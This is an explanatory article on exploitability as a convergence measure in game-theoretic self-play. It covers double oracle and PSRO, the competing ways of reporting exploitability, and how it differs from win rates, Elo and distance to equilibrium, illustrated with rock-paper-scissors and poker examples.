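# Exploitability as a measure of convergence in population-based self-play, and why it can rise during training

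## Zero-sum games, best responses and self-play with a population

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies in a two-player game is from being unbeatable. It is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to the most damaging reply to the other's strategy, and it is zero only when neither could gain by switching. Researchers use it to track programs that learn games such as poker and Stratego by playing against themselves, especially when the training method keeps its earlier strategies and adds new ones. With some of the best-known methods, exploitability can rise during training even when every step works as designed. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to introduce the game theory and the training loop that explain why.

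### Payoff matrices, mixed strategies and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player wins, the other loses. One number then describes each outcome, and if both players have finitely many strategies, a table of such numbers describes the whole game. Game theorists call this table the payoff matrix. One player picks a row, the other picks a column without seeing that choice, and the cell where they meet holds the row player's winnings. For rock-paper-scissors at one point a round, the matrix is:

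| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A player who settles on a single row or column plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and a strategy profile is the pair of strategies, pure or mixed, that the two players use. Once players randomise, what matters is the expected payoff, the average winnings over many rounds. If the row player chooses row i with probability xᵢ, the column player chooses column j with probability yⱼ, and Aᵢⱼ is the number in that cell, the row player's expected payoff is

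u(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ Aᵢⱼ yⱼ

If a player plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average payoff of +1/4. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff against a fixed opponent strategy. Mixing in rock or scissors would lower the average. In any game, the expected payoff of a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so at least one best response is always a pure strategy.

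Now suppose one player has to announce a strategy in advance. Announcing any pure strategy in rock-paper-scissors costs a point a round, while announcing "one third each" costs nothing, since every reply to it averages zero. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in this way in every finite zero-sum game. The most that the row player can guarantee by announcing first equals the least to which the column player can hold the row player by announcing first:

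max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game. Rock-paper-scissors has value 0. Other games favour one side. In Kuhn poker, a miniature card game, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both play perfectly.

A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee the value of the game. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that computing even one equilibrium is therefore useful, because it gives the payoff the first player can secure whatever the opponent does. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with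 probability one third. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) set out the standard definitions in full in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, including that of an ε-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone.

### From card games to matrices

Poker can be written as a matrix, even though players act in turn and each sees some cards but not others. An information set is everything a player knows at a moment of decision: the private card, any public cards and the bets so far. A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action at every information set the player could face. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction. Each row of the matrix is one player's plan, each column is a plan for the other player, and each cell holds the expected winnings when the two plans meet,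 averaged over the deal of the cards.

The number of plans grows quickly with the number of decisions, as Kuhn poker shows. The deck has three cards, each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and there is a single round of betting with one possible bet. With each card, the first player may face two decisions, the opening move and the reply if the opponent bets after a check. That makes six information sets with two actions each, so the first player has 2⁶ = 64 plans. The second player also has 64, so the matrix has 4,096 cells, which a computer handles easily. But each additional two-way decision doubles a player's number of plans, and a player with a hundred such decisions has about 10³⁰ plans.

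Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves a zero-sum matrix game in time polynomial in the size of the matrix. But in the intended applications the matrix is too large to write out, as Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026) observe in *Virtual Double Oracle*. Some linear programs avoid this problem by working on the tree of possible moves, but in full-size games the tree is also too large. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a program playing the video game StarCraft II has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at a single time step.

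Researchers therefore test their methods on games small enough for exact calculation: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. Leduc poker has six cards in two suits and a shared card that appears between two rounds of betting. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and make rising bids about them until one player challenges the other. In Goofspiel, both players hold the same set of numbered cards and bid them simultaneously for prizes. Wang and colleagues still included Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and a four-card Goofspiel among their test games in November 2026.

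### Why training against the latest opponent goes in circles

The simplest form of self-play trains a policy (a strategy that a program has learned) against the latest version of itself. The new version then becomes the opponent, and the process repeats. This has worked very well in chess and Go, where a player who beats the current champion usually beats the champion's weaker predecessors too.

Training each new version only against the latest one makes no progress in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth returns to rock. Each version beats the one before it but still loses a full point per round to its own counter, so none is less exploitable than the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) attributes this failure to an assumption of transitivity,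 because self-play makes progress only if beating the latest version implies beating all the earlier ones. In a purely cyclic game, wins against some opponents come with equal losses against others.

In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) reproduced the cycle with a neural network. Under plain self-play, its policy moved around the space of strategies indefinitely. They then had a single network represent several policies, each of which learned to respond to an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. Three of the policies settled on rock, paper and scissors, and the last one trained against a mixture of the three.

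A stored set of policies, called a population, helps in two ways. It preserves old opponents, so training can reveal when a new policy has forgotten how to beat one of them. It also provides policies to mix. A best response to a fixed opponent never needs to randomise, so if a process only replaces one response with the next, nothing pushes it towards the rock-paper-scissors equilibrium of playing each move one third of the time. A player who holds all three pure strategies can play that equilibrium by choosing each with equal probability.

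The oldest way to use a record of past policies is fictitious play, in which each new policy responds to the average of all previous ones. DeepMind found that this was not enough for StarCraft II and built a league, a population in which main agents try to beat everyone while others train only to expose the main agents' weaknesses. The resulting program ranked above 99.8% of active human players. The opponent mixture is therefore a design decision, and double oracle is the classical way to choose it.

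### Double oracle, step by step

The algorithm comes from robot planning. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must cross a mapped building while an adversary places hidden sensors to watch it. The robot's pure strategies are routes and the adversary's are sensor placements. Two sensors and a hundred possible locations give 4,950 placements, and there are far more routes. But if the sensors are fixed, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the best route quickly. A subroutine that returns a best response is called an oracle, and the algorithm uses one for each player.

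Each player's population starts with a single arbitrary strategy. One iteration then runs as follows.

1. Fill in the payoff table for every pairing of strategies from the two populations. After the first iteration, only the new row and the new column need work.
2. Solve the restricted game, in which players may choose only from their populations, for a Nash equilibrium. Its two mixed strategies are the current mixture.
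3. For each player, find a best response to the other player's current mixture, searching all the strategies of the full game.
4. Add each response to that player's population and begin again. If both responses were there already, stop and report the current mixture.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, the run is short:

| Iteration | Each player's population | Current mixture | Best response | What the response earns |
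|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | always rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | always paper | scissors | 1 |
| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | one third each | any (all tie) | 0 |

Standard double oracle stops at the third iteration because it has no useful policy left to add. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through the same example but adds the uniform mixture as a fourth policy.

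In a finite game, the algorithm always stops at a Nash equilibrium. Every iteration before the last adds at least one new pure strategy to at least one population, and there are only finitely many to add. When the algorithm stops, both best responses already belong to the populations. The current mixture is an equilibrium of the restricted game, so neither best response earns more than the mixture does. Since they are best responses in the full game, no other strategy earns more either, so the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the full game.

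The algorithm may still add every strategy before it converges, as it must in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses all three. But large games can sometimes be solved with only a small part of their strategies, as the robot problem was. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues solved the game in 30 iterations and 18.3 seconds, against 8,713 seconds for direct linear programming. Part of that gap arose because the linear-programming software ran short of memory, but on the smallest problem the times were still 1.9 and 56.8 seconds. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that tens or hundreds of iterations usually suffice in practice, even in games too large to enumerate.

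Users can stop the algorithm before it fully converges. The row player's best response earns some amount U against the column player's current mixture, so the value of the game to the row player is at most U. The column player's best response limits the row player's current mixture to some amount L, so the value is at least L. McMahan and colleagues suggest stopping once U − L, which is the exploitability of the current pair of mixtures, falls below a chosen tolerance.

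Applications commonly use a different rule, according to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), and stop when the equilibrium payoff of the restricted game barely changes from one iteration to the next. This is a much weaker test. In the run above, the restricted game has value 0 at every iteration, so the rule would stop training at the second iteration, when both players play paper and an opponent could win a full point by playing scissors.

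### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle needs exact best responses and exact payoffs, and neither is available when a strategy is a neural network that plays a long game with hidden information. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) adapted double oracle to that setting as policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

PSRO replaces the exact oracle with reinforcement learning. At the start of each training game, the program draws an opponent from the other player's current mixture, and the learner improves by trial and error. Because the mixture and its policies stay fixed while the learner trains, the task is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The result is an approximate best response, which may earn less than the true one. The payoff table is also approximate, since the program fills each cell by averaging the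 results of many games between the two policies.

PSRO also changes step 2. Instead of always computing an equilibrium, it accepts any meta-strategy solver, which is a rule that turns the payoff table into the current mixture. Several older methods are special cases. With an exact equilibrium solver in a two-player game, PSRO is double oracle. With a solver that puts all the weight on the newest opponent, it is iterated best response, with the cycling described above. With a solver that spreads the weight evenly over all past policies, it is fictitious play.

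Lanctot and colleagues wanted other solvers because a policy that trains only against an equilibrium of the restricted game gets no practice in situations which that equilibrium never reaches. Their own solver, projected replicator dynamics, repeatedly shifts probability towards policies that earn more than the average, but keeps every policy at or above a fixed minimum probability. Every stored policy therefore continues to appear as an opponent, but the current mixture is no longer exactly an equilibrium, even of the restricted game.

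Both parts of the idea have earlier origins. According to Wellman and colleagues, simulated payoff tables go back at least to William Walsh's 2001 doctoral thesis, which estimated the payoffs of bidding strategies in a supply-chain game. Researchers in co-evolution, who breed competing populations of programs, had already encountered the same cycling and forgetting, and Bighashdel and colleagues describe the "Nash memory" of 2003 as one of their remedies. More recently, *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the reinforcement learner in the loop with a language model that writes each new policy as a program.

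PSRO with an equilibrium solver has the same convergence guarantee as double oracle in finite games, provided that the learner always has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists. But in large games, researchers usually stop long before convergence. McAleer and colleagues warn that the resulting intermediate mixture can be more exploitable than the one the run started with.

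## Exploitability: definition, calculation and what it does not measure

Exploitability, the gap U − L in the stopping rule for double oracle, is the sum of one shortfall for each player. The value of the game cancels in this sum, so anyone who can find best responses can compute exploitability without knowing that value.

### Why the value of the game cancels

Suppose the row player uses strategy x and the opponent finds the best reply. The row player then receives the minimum of u(x, y′) over all the column player's strategies y′, whereas an optimal strategy would have secured v. The row player's shortfall is

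v − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The column player wants u to be low. An optimal strategy would hold the row player to v, but strategy y lets a best-responding row player collect more, so the column player's shortfall is

max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v

Exploitability is the sum of the two:

[v − min over y′ of u(x, y′)] + [max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v]

= max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′) + (v − v)

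= max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

The value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and only the two best-response payoffs remain. This is convenient in large games, where the value may be unknown. Nobody knew the value of two-player limit Texas hold'em when Johanson, Waugh and colleagues measured programs that played it in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011). They reasoned that if the players swap seats after each hand, the advantage of one seat offsets the disadvantage of the other, so a pair of hands has value zero.

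Many papers start from gains instead of shortfalls. The row player could gain max u(x′, y) − u(x, y) by switching to a best response, and the column player could gain u(x, y) − min u(x, y′). The u(x, y) terms cancel in the sum, so the total is the same, but the split between the players can differ. If the row player always plays rock and the column player always plays paper, the row player loses a point and could win one with scissors, a gain of 2, while the column player has nothing to gain. With shortfalls, each player's worst-case payoff is 1 below the game's value of 0, so the total is also 2.

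Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Neither player's gain can be negative, because a player can always keep the current strategy. The gains therefore sum to zero only if both are zero, which means that neither player can gain by switching alone, the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, both gains are zero at any equilibrium, and so is their sum.

### Calculating it for rock-paper-scissors

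Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Against this player, rock earns s − p, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. A best response earns the largest of the three. The last column of the table gives the exploitability when both players use the same strategy. This is twice the best response's earnings because the game has value 0.

| Strategy | Rock earns | Paper earns | Scissors earns | Exploitability |
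|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Half rock, half paper | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 34% rock, 33% paper, 33% scissors | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one player uses the uniform mixture and the other always plays rock, the exploitability is 0 + 1 = 1, all of it due to the second player.

In the double oracle run on this game, the mixture goes from always rock to always paper to one third each, so exploitability is 2, then 2, then 0. Each player's population doubled between the first two iterations, but exploitability did not change. Both players already held rock and paper at the second iteration, and playing them half and half would have given an exploitability of 1. The value of 2 therefore describes the mixture that double oracle chose, not the best mixture its population allowed.

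### Sums, averages, maxima and milliblinds

Published "exploitability" figures for the same pair of strategies can differ by a factor of two, because some sources report the sum of the two gains and others report half of it. The sum is also called NashConv or the duality gap. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, treat exploitability and NashConv as synonyms, and Wang and colleagues also use the sum. Johanson and colleagues use half the sum, as do *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) and OpenSpiel, a widely used open-source library of games and learning algorithms. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) had to convert between the two measures to compare the library's results with the original publications. Here, exploitability means the sum unless a figure is labelled otherwise.

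Some authors take the larger of the two numbers instead of adding them. Bighashdel and colleagues note that this is the more standard choice in game theory, because it matches the definition of an ε-equilibrium. With a maximum, however, it matters whether the author starts from gains or from shortfalls, as always rock against always paper shows:

| Convention | Rock against paper |
|---|---|
| Sum | 2 |
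| Average over the two players | 1 |
| Larger gain | 2 |
| Larger shortfall | 1 |

Papers also use ε differently. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) requires the sum of the gains to be at most ε, while Martin and Sandholm require only the larger gain to be at most ε. A profile that meets their condition can therefore have a sum as high as 2ε.

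Poker researchers also use their own unit, the milliblind, which is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in one seat and half a big blind in the other. Johanson and colleagues average the two seats and report 750 milliblinds per game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the same strategy a NashConv of 1.50 big blinds. Multiplying the first figure by two, for the two players, and dividing by 1,000 gives the second. The same conversion turns the 1,163.48 milliblinds per game reported for a player who always calls into 2.33 big blinds.

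### Separability and convexity

Exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game, max u(x′, y) − min u(x, y′), splits into one term that depends only on y and another that depends only on x. Therefore, if two profiles both have zero exploitability, the row strategy from one and the column strategy from the other also form an equilibrium. The split also makes it meaningful to rate a single poker program without naming an opponent, by adding up how far its worst-case result falls below the game's value in each seat.

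Exploitability is also convex. If (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are two profiles and p is a number between 0 and 1, blending them in proportions p and 1 − p gives a profile whose exploitability is at most

p × exploitability(x₁, y₁) + (1 − p) × exploitability(x₂, y₂)

This is because an opponent facing the blend must choose one reply for both parts, but could choose the best reply to each if it faced them separately. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing rock and always playing paper both score 2, and an even blend of them scores 1.

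Exploitability is convex, so from any profile that is not an equilibrium, some direction reduces it. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*. Their algorithm solves a small linear program at each step to find the direction of steepest descent, and they prove that exploitability shrinks geometrically until the profile is close to equilibrium. The method assumes a known payoff matrix, which PSRO does not have. Double oracle instead gets its mixtures by solving the restricted game, and the solution may have higher exploitability than the previous mixture.

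Exploitability is convex in the probabilities a player assigns to complete plans, but not in the weights of a neural network. In *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019) train each player's policy against a best response to it. They guarantee only a local optimum for policies in general, but give stronger guarantees for policies stored as a table with a separate entry for every decision.

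### Regret

Bighashdel and colleagues use the word "regret" for a player's gain from switching to a best response. In online learning, where the players repeat the same game for many rounds, regret is a running total: what the best single strategy would have earned over all the rounds so far, minus what the player actually earned. If the players use strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t, their regrets after T rounds are

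R₁ = max over x′ of Σₜ u(x′, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y′ of Σₜ u(xₜ, y′)

The actual earnings cancel when the two are added. Since expected payoffs are averages, the total that x′ would have earned against all the yₜ is T times what x′ earns against the average strategy ȳ, and the same holds for the other player. Dividing by T gives

exploitability(x̄, ȳ) = (R₁ + R₂) / T

Wang and colleagues state the relation as an upper bound, which is enough to prove convergence. If both players' regrets grow more slowly than the number of rounds, their average strategies approach equilibrium. They cite multiplicative weights, a standard method that gives more probability to strategies that would have earned more so far. With k strategies, T rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, its regret is at most √(2T ln k). If both players use it with 64 strategies each for 10,000 rounds, the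 exploitability of their average strategies is at most 0.058.

The equation applies only to average play. Suppose both players choose rock in the first round, paper in the second and scissors in the third. In every round the current profile has an exploitability of 2. However, the players have tied all three rounds, and no fixed strategy would have done better, so both regrets are zero. Each player's average strategy plays each move one third of the time, and the exploitability of the average is zero. If both return to rock in the fourth round, each player would have earned one point in total by always playing paper, so each regret is 1 and the exploitability of the average rises to (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. A training curve is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies whether it tracks the average strategy or the latest one.

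The bound is also limited when players know only part of the game. If a player compares its actual earnings only with what strategies in the population would have earned, the regrets bound what those strategies could gain, but an undiscovered strategy might still gain much more. The convergence rate that Wang and colleagues prove for their own algorithm has this limitation.

### Win rates, Elo and training reward

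Timbers and colleagues showed how far a match result can differ from exploitability in Leduc poker. They trained an agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, and matched it against a nearly perfect strategy computed by the poker-solving algorithm CFR+. The agent lost an average of 0.72 chips per game. Its NashConv was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player who acts at random. NashConv adds the losses from both seats, so a best response would have won half of 4.78, or 2.39 chips per game, from the agent. The CFR+ strategy won about 30% of that.

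CFR+ was working as intended, since an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game but does not try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors, for example, only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock. A strategy can therefore have a large flaw that barely shows in its results against a near-equilibrium opponent. The flaw was more visible in the same experiment in Liar's Dice, where CFR+ won 0.655 out of a possible 0.79.

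Johanson and colleagues had found a similar mismatch among seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. They calculated each program's exact exploitability and compared it with the program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry. All figures are in milliblinds per game, and exploitability is averaged over the two seats.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
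|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as the best program, yet it won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all entrants. Its designers had given up some worst-case safety to win more from weak opponents.

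Elo ratings do not measure exploitability, and they depend on which players enter the tournament. An Elo rating is a single number per player, fitted so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their match result. In a tournament between always rock, always paper, always scissors and the uniform mixture, all four break even and get equal ratings, although the uniform mixture is the only one that no opponent can exploit. Adding two more players who always choose scissors gives rock the highest rating but leaves its exploitability unchanged, because exploitability does not depend on who enters.

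Two Go programs give a less artificial example. In the revised version of *Approximate exploitability*, one AlphaZero-style program won only 23.25% of its games against another, a deficit of 207 Elo points. A specially trained opponent nevertheless beat the weaker program in only about 20% of games and the stronger one in about 40%. These percentages are lower bounds, since a better-trained opponent might have won more often, and training the opponent in stages raised its success to around 90%. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not establish, that the weaker program is less exploitable.

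Exploitability and head-to-head results often agree. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared several families of algorithms and found broadly the same pattern in both, with PSRO largely uncompetitive on each measure. *NashPG* (2025) reports exact exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker and adds head-to-head matches of 1,024 games in environments too large for exact calculation.

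The learner's own training reward is a poorer guide than either. In PSRO, a new policy's reward against the current mixture helps measure the exploitability of that mixture, not of the new policy. In the double oracle run on rock-paper-scissors, paper and then scissors each earned the maximum reward of 1 when added, although always playing either one has an exploitability of 2. If a policy trains against an exact copy of itself in a symmetric game, its average reward is zero throughout training.

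*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect. Its system uses language models to write game-playing programs and selects among them by their results against particular opponents. One component that emerged guesses an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability in Leduc poker from 0.91 to 1.21 (1.81 to 2.41 when expressed as sums rather than averages), because a deceptive opponent can exploit its guesses.

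### A worst-case figure

The best response in the definition is an opponent that knows the exact probability of every choice the player might make, but not the player's cards or the outcome of any random choice, and has unlimited time to prepare. Exploitability is how much this opponent would win. It does not measure how hard the winning strategy is to find, or how likely a real opponent is to find it.

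Timbers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chess programs, a strong one that loses to a single clever line of play and one that resigns at the start of every game. If the strong program always chooses the same moves, an opponent who knows the clever line can repeat it and win every game. The two programs then have the same exploitability, although the first is obviously the better player. In a game that has only wins, draws and losses and does not require randomised play, a player with one such weakness is as exploitable as a player with many.

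Poker payoffs vary more finely, but two strategies can still have similar exploitability when one is much harder to learn to exploit. In the revised *Approximate exploitability*, exploitability in Leduc poker, averaged over the seats, is 1 for always folding and 1.01 for a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+. A learning opponent took much longer to exploit the CFR+ strategy. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose recording how much training an exploiter needs as well as how much it finally wins.

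How much the worst case matters in practice depends on how freely opponents can study the player. According to Johanson and colleagues, a strong human professional aims to win at least 50 milliblinds per game, and their least exploitable program could lose 135. They thought it unlikely, however, that an adversary could win that much without knowing the complete strategy in advance. Someone who can copy a deployed program, or play it thousands of times, is much closer to the ideal best response than a stranger in a single match.

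### More than two players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero

Martin and Sandholm define exploitability for any game as the sum of the players' gains. It is still zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, but a low value no longer guarantees safety.

Each player's gain in the formula assumes that the other players keep their strategies, so the sum of the gains does not measure what a group can gain by switching together. For example, in a three-player zero-sum game, each player chooses heads or tails, and a player whose choice differs from the other two pays each of them a point. When all three choose at random, no player can gain by switching alone, so the sum is zero. But if two players both switch to always choosing heads, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point per round.

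When two players' interests partly coincide, exploitability no longer splits into a separate term for each player. Two drivers approach each other and each must choose the left or the right side of the road, earning 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, each with an exploitability of zero. If one driver follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both earn nothing and each could gain a point by switching, so the exploitability is 2. The exploitability of a driver's strategy therefore can't be defined independently of the other driver's strategy.

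Convexity fails in this game too. Both drivers choosing sides by coin flip is also an equilibrium. Halfway between "both left" and the coin flip, each driver chooses left three quarters of the time. They match with probability 5/8, and either could raise this to 3/4 by always choosing left. That is a gain of 1/8 each, so the exploitability is 1/4, although it is zero at both equilibria. Martin and Sandholm prove convexity for two-player constant-sum games and for one multiplayer class, constant-sum games that break down into games between pairs of players.

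Li and colleagues use exploitability for an initial test on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. Their full test set has more than 400 games, including multiplayer games and games that are not zero-sum. In each game they rank programs with AlphaRank, which models how programs would displace one another in a competing population. They argue that Elo ratings and minimax equilibria fail in multiplayer and non-zero-sum games, where programs can beat one another in cycles.

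## How far an approximate equilibrium is from a true one

If a training run on a two-player zero-sum game stops at an exploitability of 0.02, the amounts each player could gain by switching alone to a best response add up to 0.02. People often confuse this distance in payoff with two others: how much probability the players would have to move to reach equilibrium strategies, and how much of the full game the restricted game leaves out. A pair of strategies can be close to equilibrium by one of these measures and far from it by another.

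### What a small exploitability guarantees

Suppose the pair (x, y) has exploitability ε. This is the sum of the two players' shortfalls from the game's value v. Neither shortfall can be negative, so neither exceeds ε. The row player therefore earns at least v − ε on average by playing x, and the column player concedes at most v + ε on average by playing y. Each bound holds whatever the other player does.

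The pair is also an ε-equilibrium, as *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) proves in the same way from the players' gains. An ε-equilibrium, however, may have an exploitability of up to 2ε, as *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) notes, so a player in it may fall short of the game's value by more than ε. In the following game, the cells hold the row player's winnings:

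| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The value of the game is 0, since the row player can always choose top. If the players choose bottom and left, each could gain 0.01 by switching, so the pair is a 0.01-equilibrium. But a row player who always chooses bottom loses 0.02 to an opponent who chooses right. The pair's exploitability is the sum of the two gains, 0.02, which bounds this loss.

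*Student of Games* (2021) describes an equilibrium strategy as perfect defence, because no opponent can expect to beat it. This holds if the value of the game is zero or the players alternate seats. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand even at equilibrium, and an approximate equilibrium strategy can lose up to ε more. The guarantee also applies only to average results. If each round wins or loses one point, an average loss of 0.01 points per round takes about 38,000 rounds to exceed the usual 95% margin of error.

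Whether an exploitability of 0.01 is small depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies exploitability by 100 but leaves the equilibria unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore divide their figures by the number of players, two, and by the largest payoff in the game. That payoff is 2 chips in Kuhn poker and 13 in Leduc poker. Their lowest average result in Kuhn poker, 0.00120, converts to 0.0048 chips per hand for both players together, less than a tenth of the first player's expected loss at equilibrium. In Leduc poker, 0.00120 would be 0.031 chips.

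Dividing exploitability by the largest payoff can also make a bad strategy look good, because payoffs that large may be rare. In Leduc poker, the largest payoff is 13 chips, which players rarely win or lose. Random play has a NashConv of 4.74, or an exploitability of 2.37, which is only 0.18 after dividing by 13. It is therefore useful to compare a strategy's exploitability with that of random play as well.

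### From closeness in strategy to low exploitability

The simplest measure of distance between two mixed strategies is the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. To get from 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors to one third each, a player moves 1/150 of the total probability from rock to paper and scissors.

Let D be the payoff range, the largest entry in the matrix minus the smallest. Moving an amount m of probability changes the expected payoff against any fixed opponent by at most D × m. If the row player's strategy x is a distance m₁ from an equilibrium strategy x\*, then for every reply y′,

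u(x, y′) ≥ u(x\*, y′) − D m₁ ≥ v − D m₁

The row player's shortfall is therefore at most D m₁. The same argument limits the column player's shortfall to D m₂, and adding the two gives

exploitability(x, y) ≤ D (m₁ + m₂)

In rock-paper-scissors, D is 2. When both players use the 34% mixture, the bound is 2 × (1/150 + 1/150), or about 0.027, and the exact exploitability is 0.02.

In a sequential game, strategies are distributions over complete plans, and small changes at many decisions add up. A player who departs from an equilibrium strategy with probability 1% at each of a hundred information sets may have moved 63% of the probability over plans, since a plan has no changes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. However, a single play of the game reaches only a few of those information sets. If it reaches at most three, the chance that any change affects the play is below 3%, so the shortfall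 is below 3% of D.

### Why low exploitability does not imply closeness in strategy

In a symmetric game with two actions, A and B, where B beats A by 0.01 and equal choices tie, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose B. If both always choose A, each could gain 0.01 by switching, so exploitability is only 0.02. But to reach the equilibrium, both players would have to move all their probability from A to B, which is the greatest distance possible.

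This can also happen in a game with larger payoffs. Suppose there is a third action, C, which loses one point to both A and B. Payoffs now range from −1 to 1, but the only equilibrium is still for both players to choose B, and always choosing A still has an exploitability of 0.02.

In the two-action game, if the players choose A with probabilities a and b, exploitability is 0.01 × (a + b), and the total probability they need to move to reach equilibrium is a + b. The distance in strategy is therefore 100 times the exploitability. With a winning margin of 0.0001, it would be 10,000 times the exploitability. If the margin were zero, A would also be an equilibrium strategy and the distance would be zero. A tiny change in the payoffs can therefore move the nearest equilibrium from one end of the strategy space to the other, while exploitability hardly changes.

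Su, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2025), in *Breaking 1/ε Barrier in Quantum Zero-Sum Games*, call a small payoff gap "weak approximation" and closeness to an equilibrium "strong approximation". They study games where players choose quantum states, but they also explain the ordinary case. In a fixed game, exploitability cannot shrink to zero while the strategies stay far from every equilibrium, because it varies continuously and is zero only at equilibria. It remains open how small exploitability must be before the strategies are close.

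For matrix games, the relation is linear. Every payoff matrix has a finite constant K such that, for every pair of strategies,

distance to the nearest equilibrium ≤ K × exploitability

Such an inequality is called an error bound. It holds because exploitability is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the probabilities, so its graph consists of flat faces and rises from its minimum with at least some fixed slope. A function like x⁴, by contrast, flattens out near its minimum, where a large change in x barely changes its value. The sets of quantum strategies are curved, and Su and colleagues can guarantee a linear bound only under an extra condition on the equilibria.

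Earlier researchers had proved that K is always finite without showing how to calculate it. In *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm*, Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina (2010) derived an exact formula for the smallest K that works. However, they warn that evaluating the formula, which takes the worst case over all pairs of strategies that are not equilibria, may be as hard as solving the game. In practice, K is usually unknown even when the exploitability of a pair is known.

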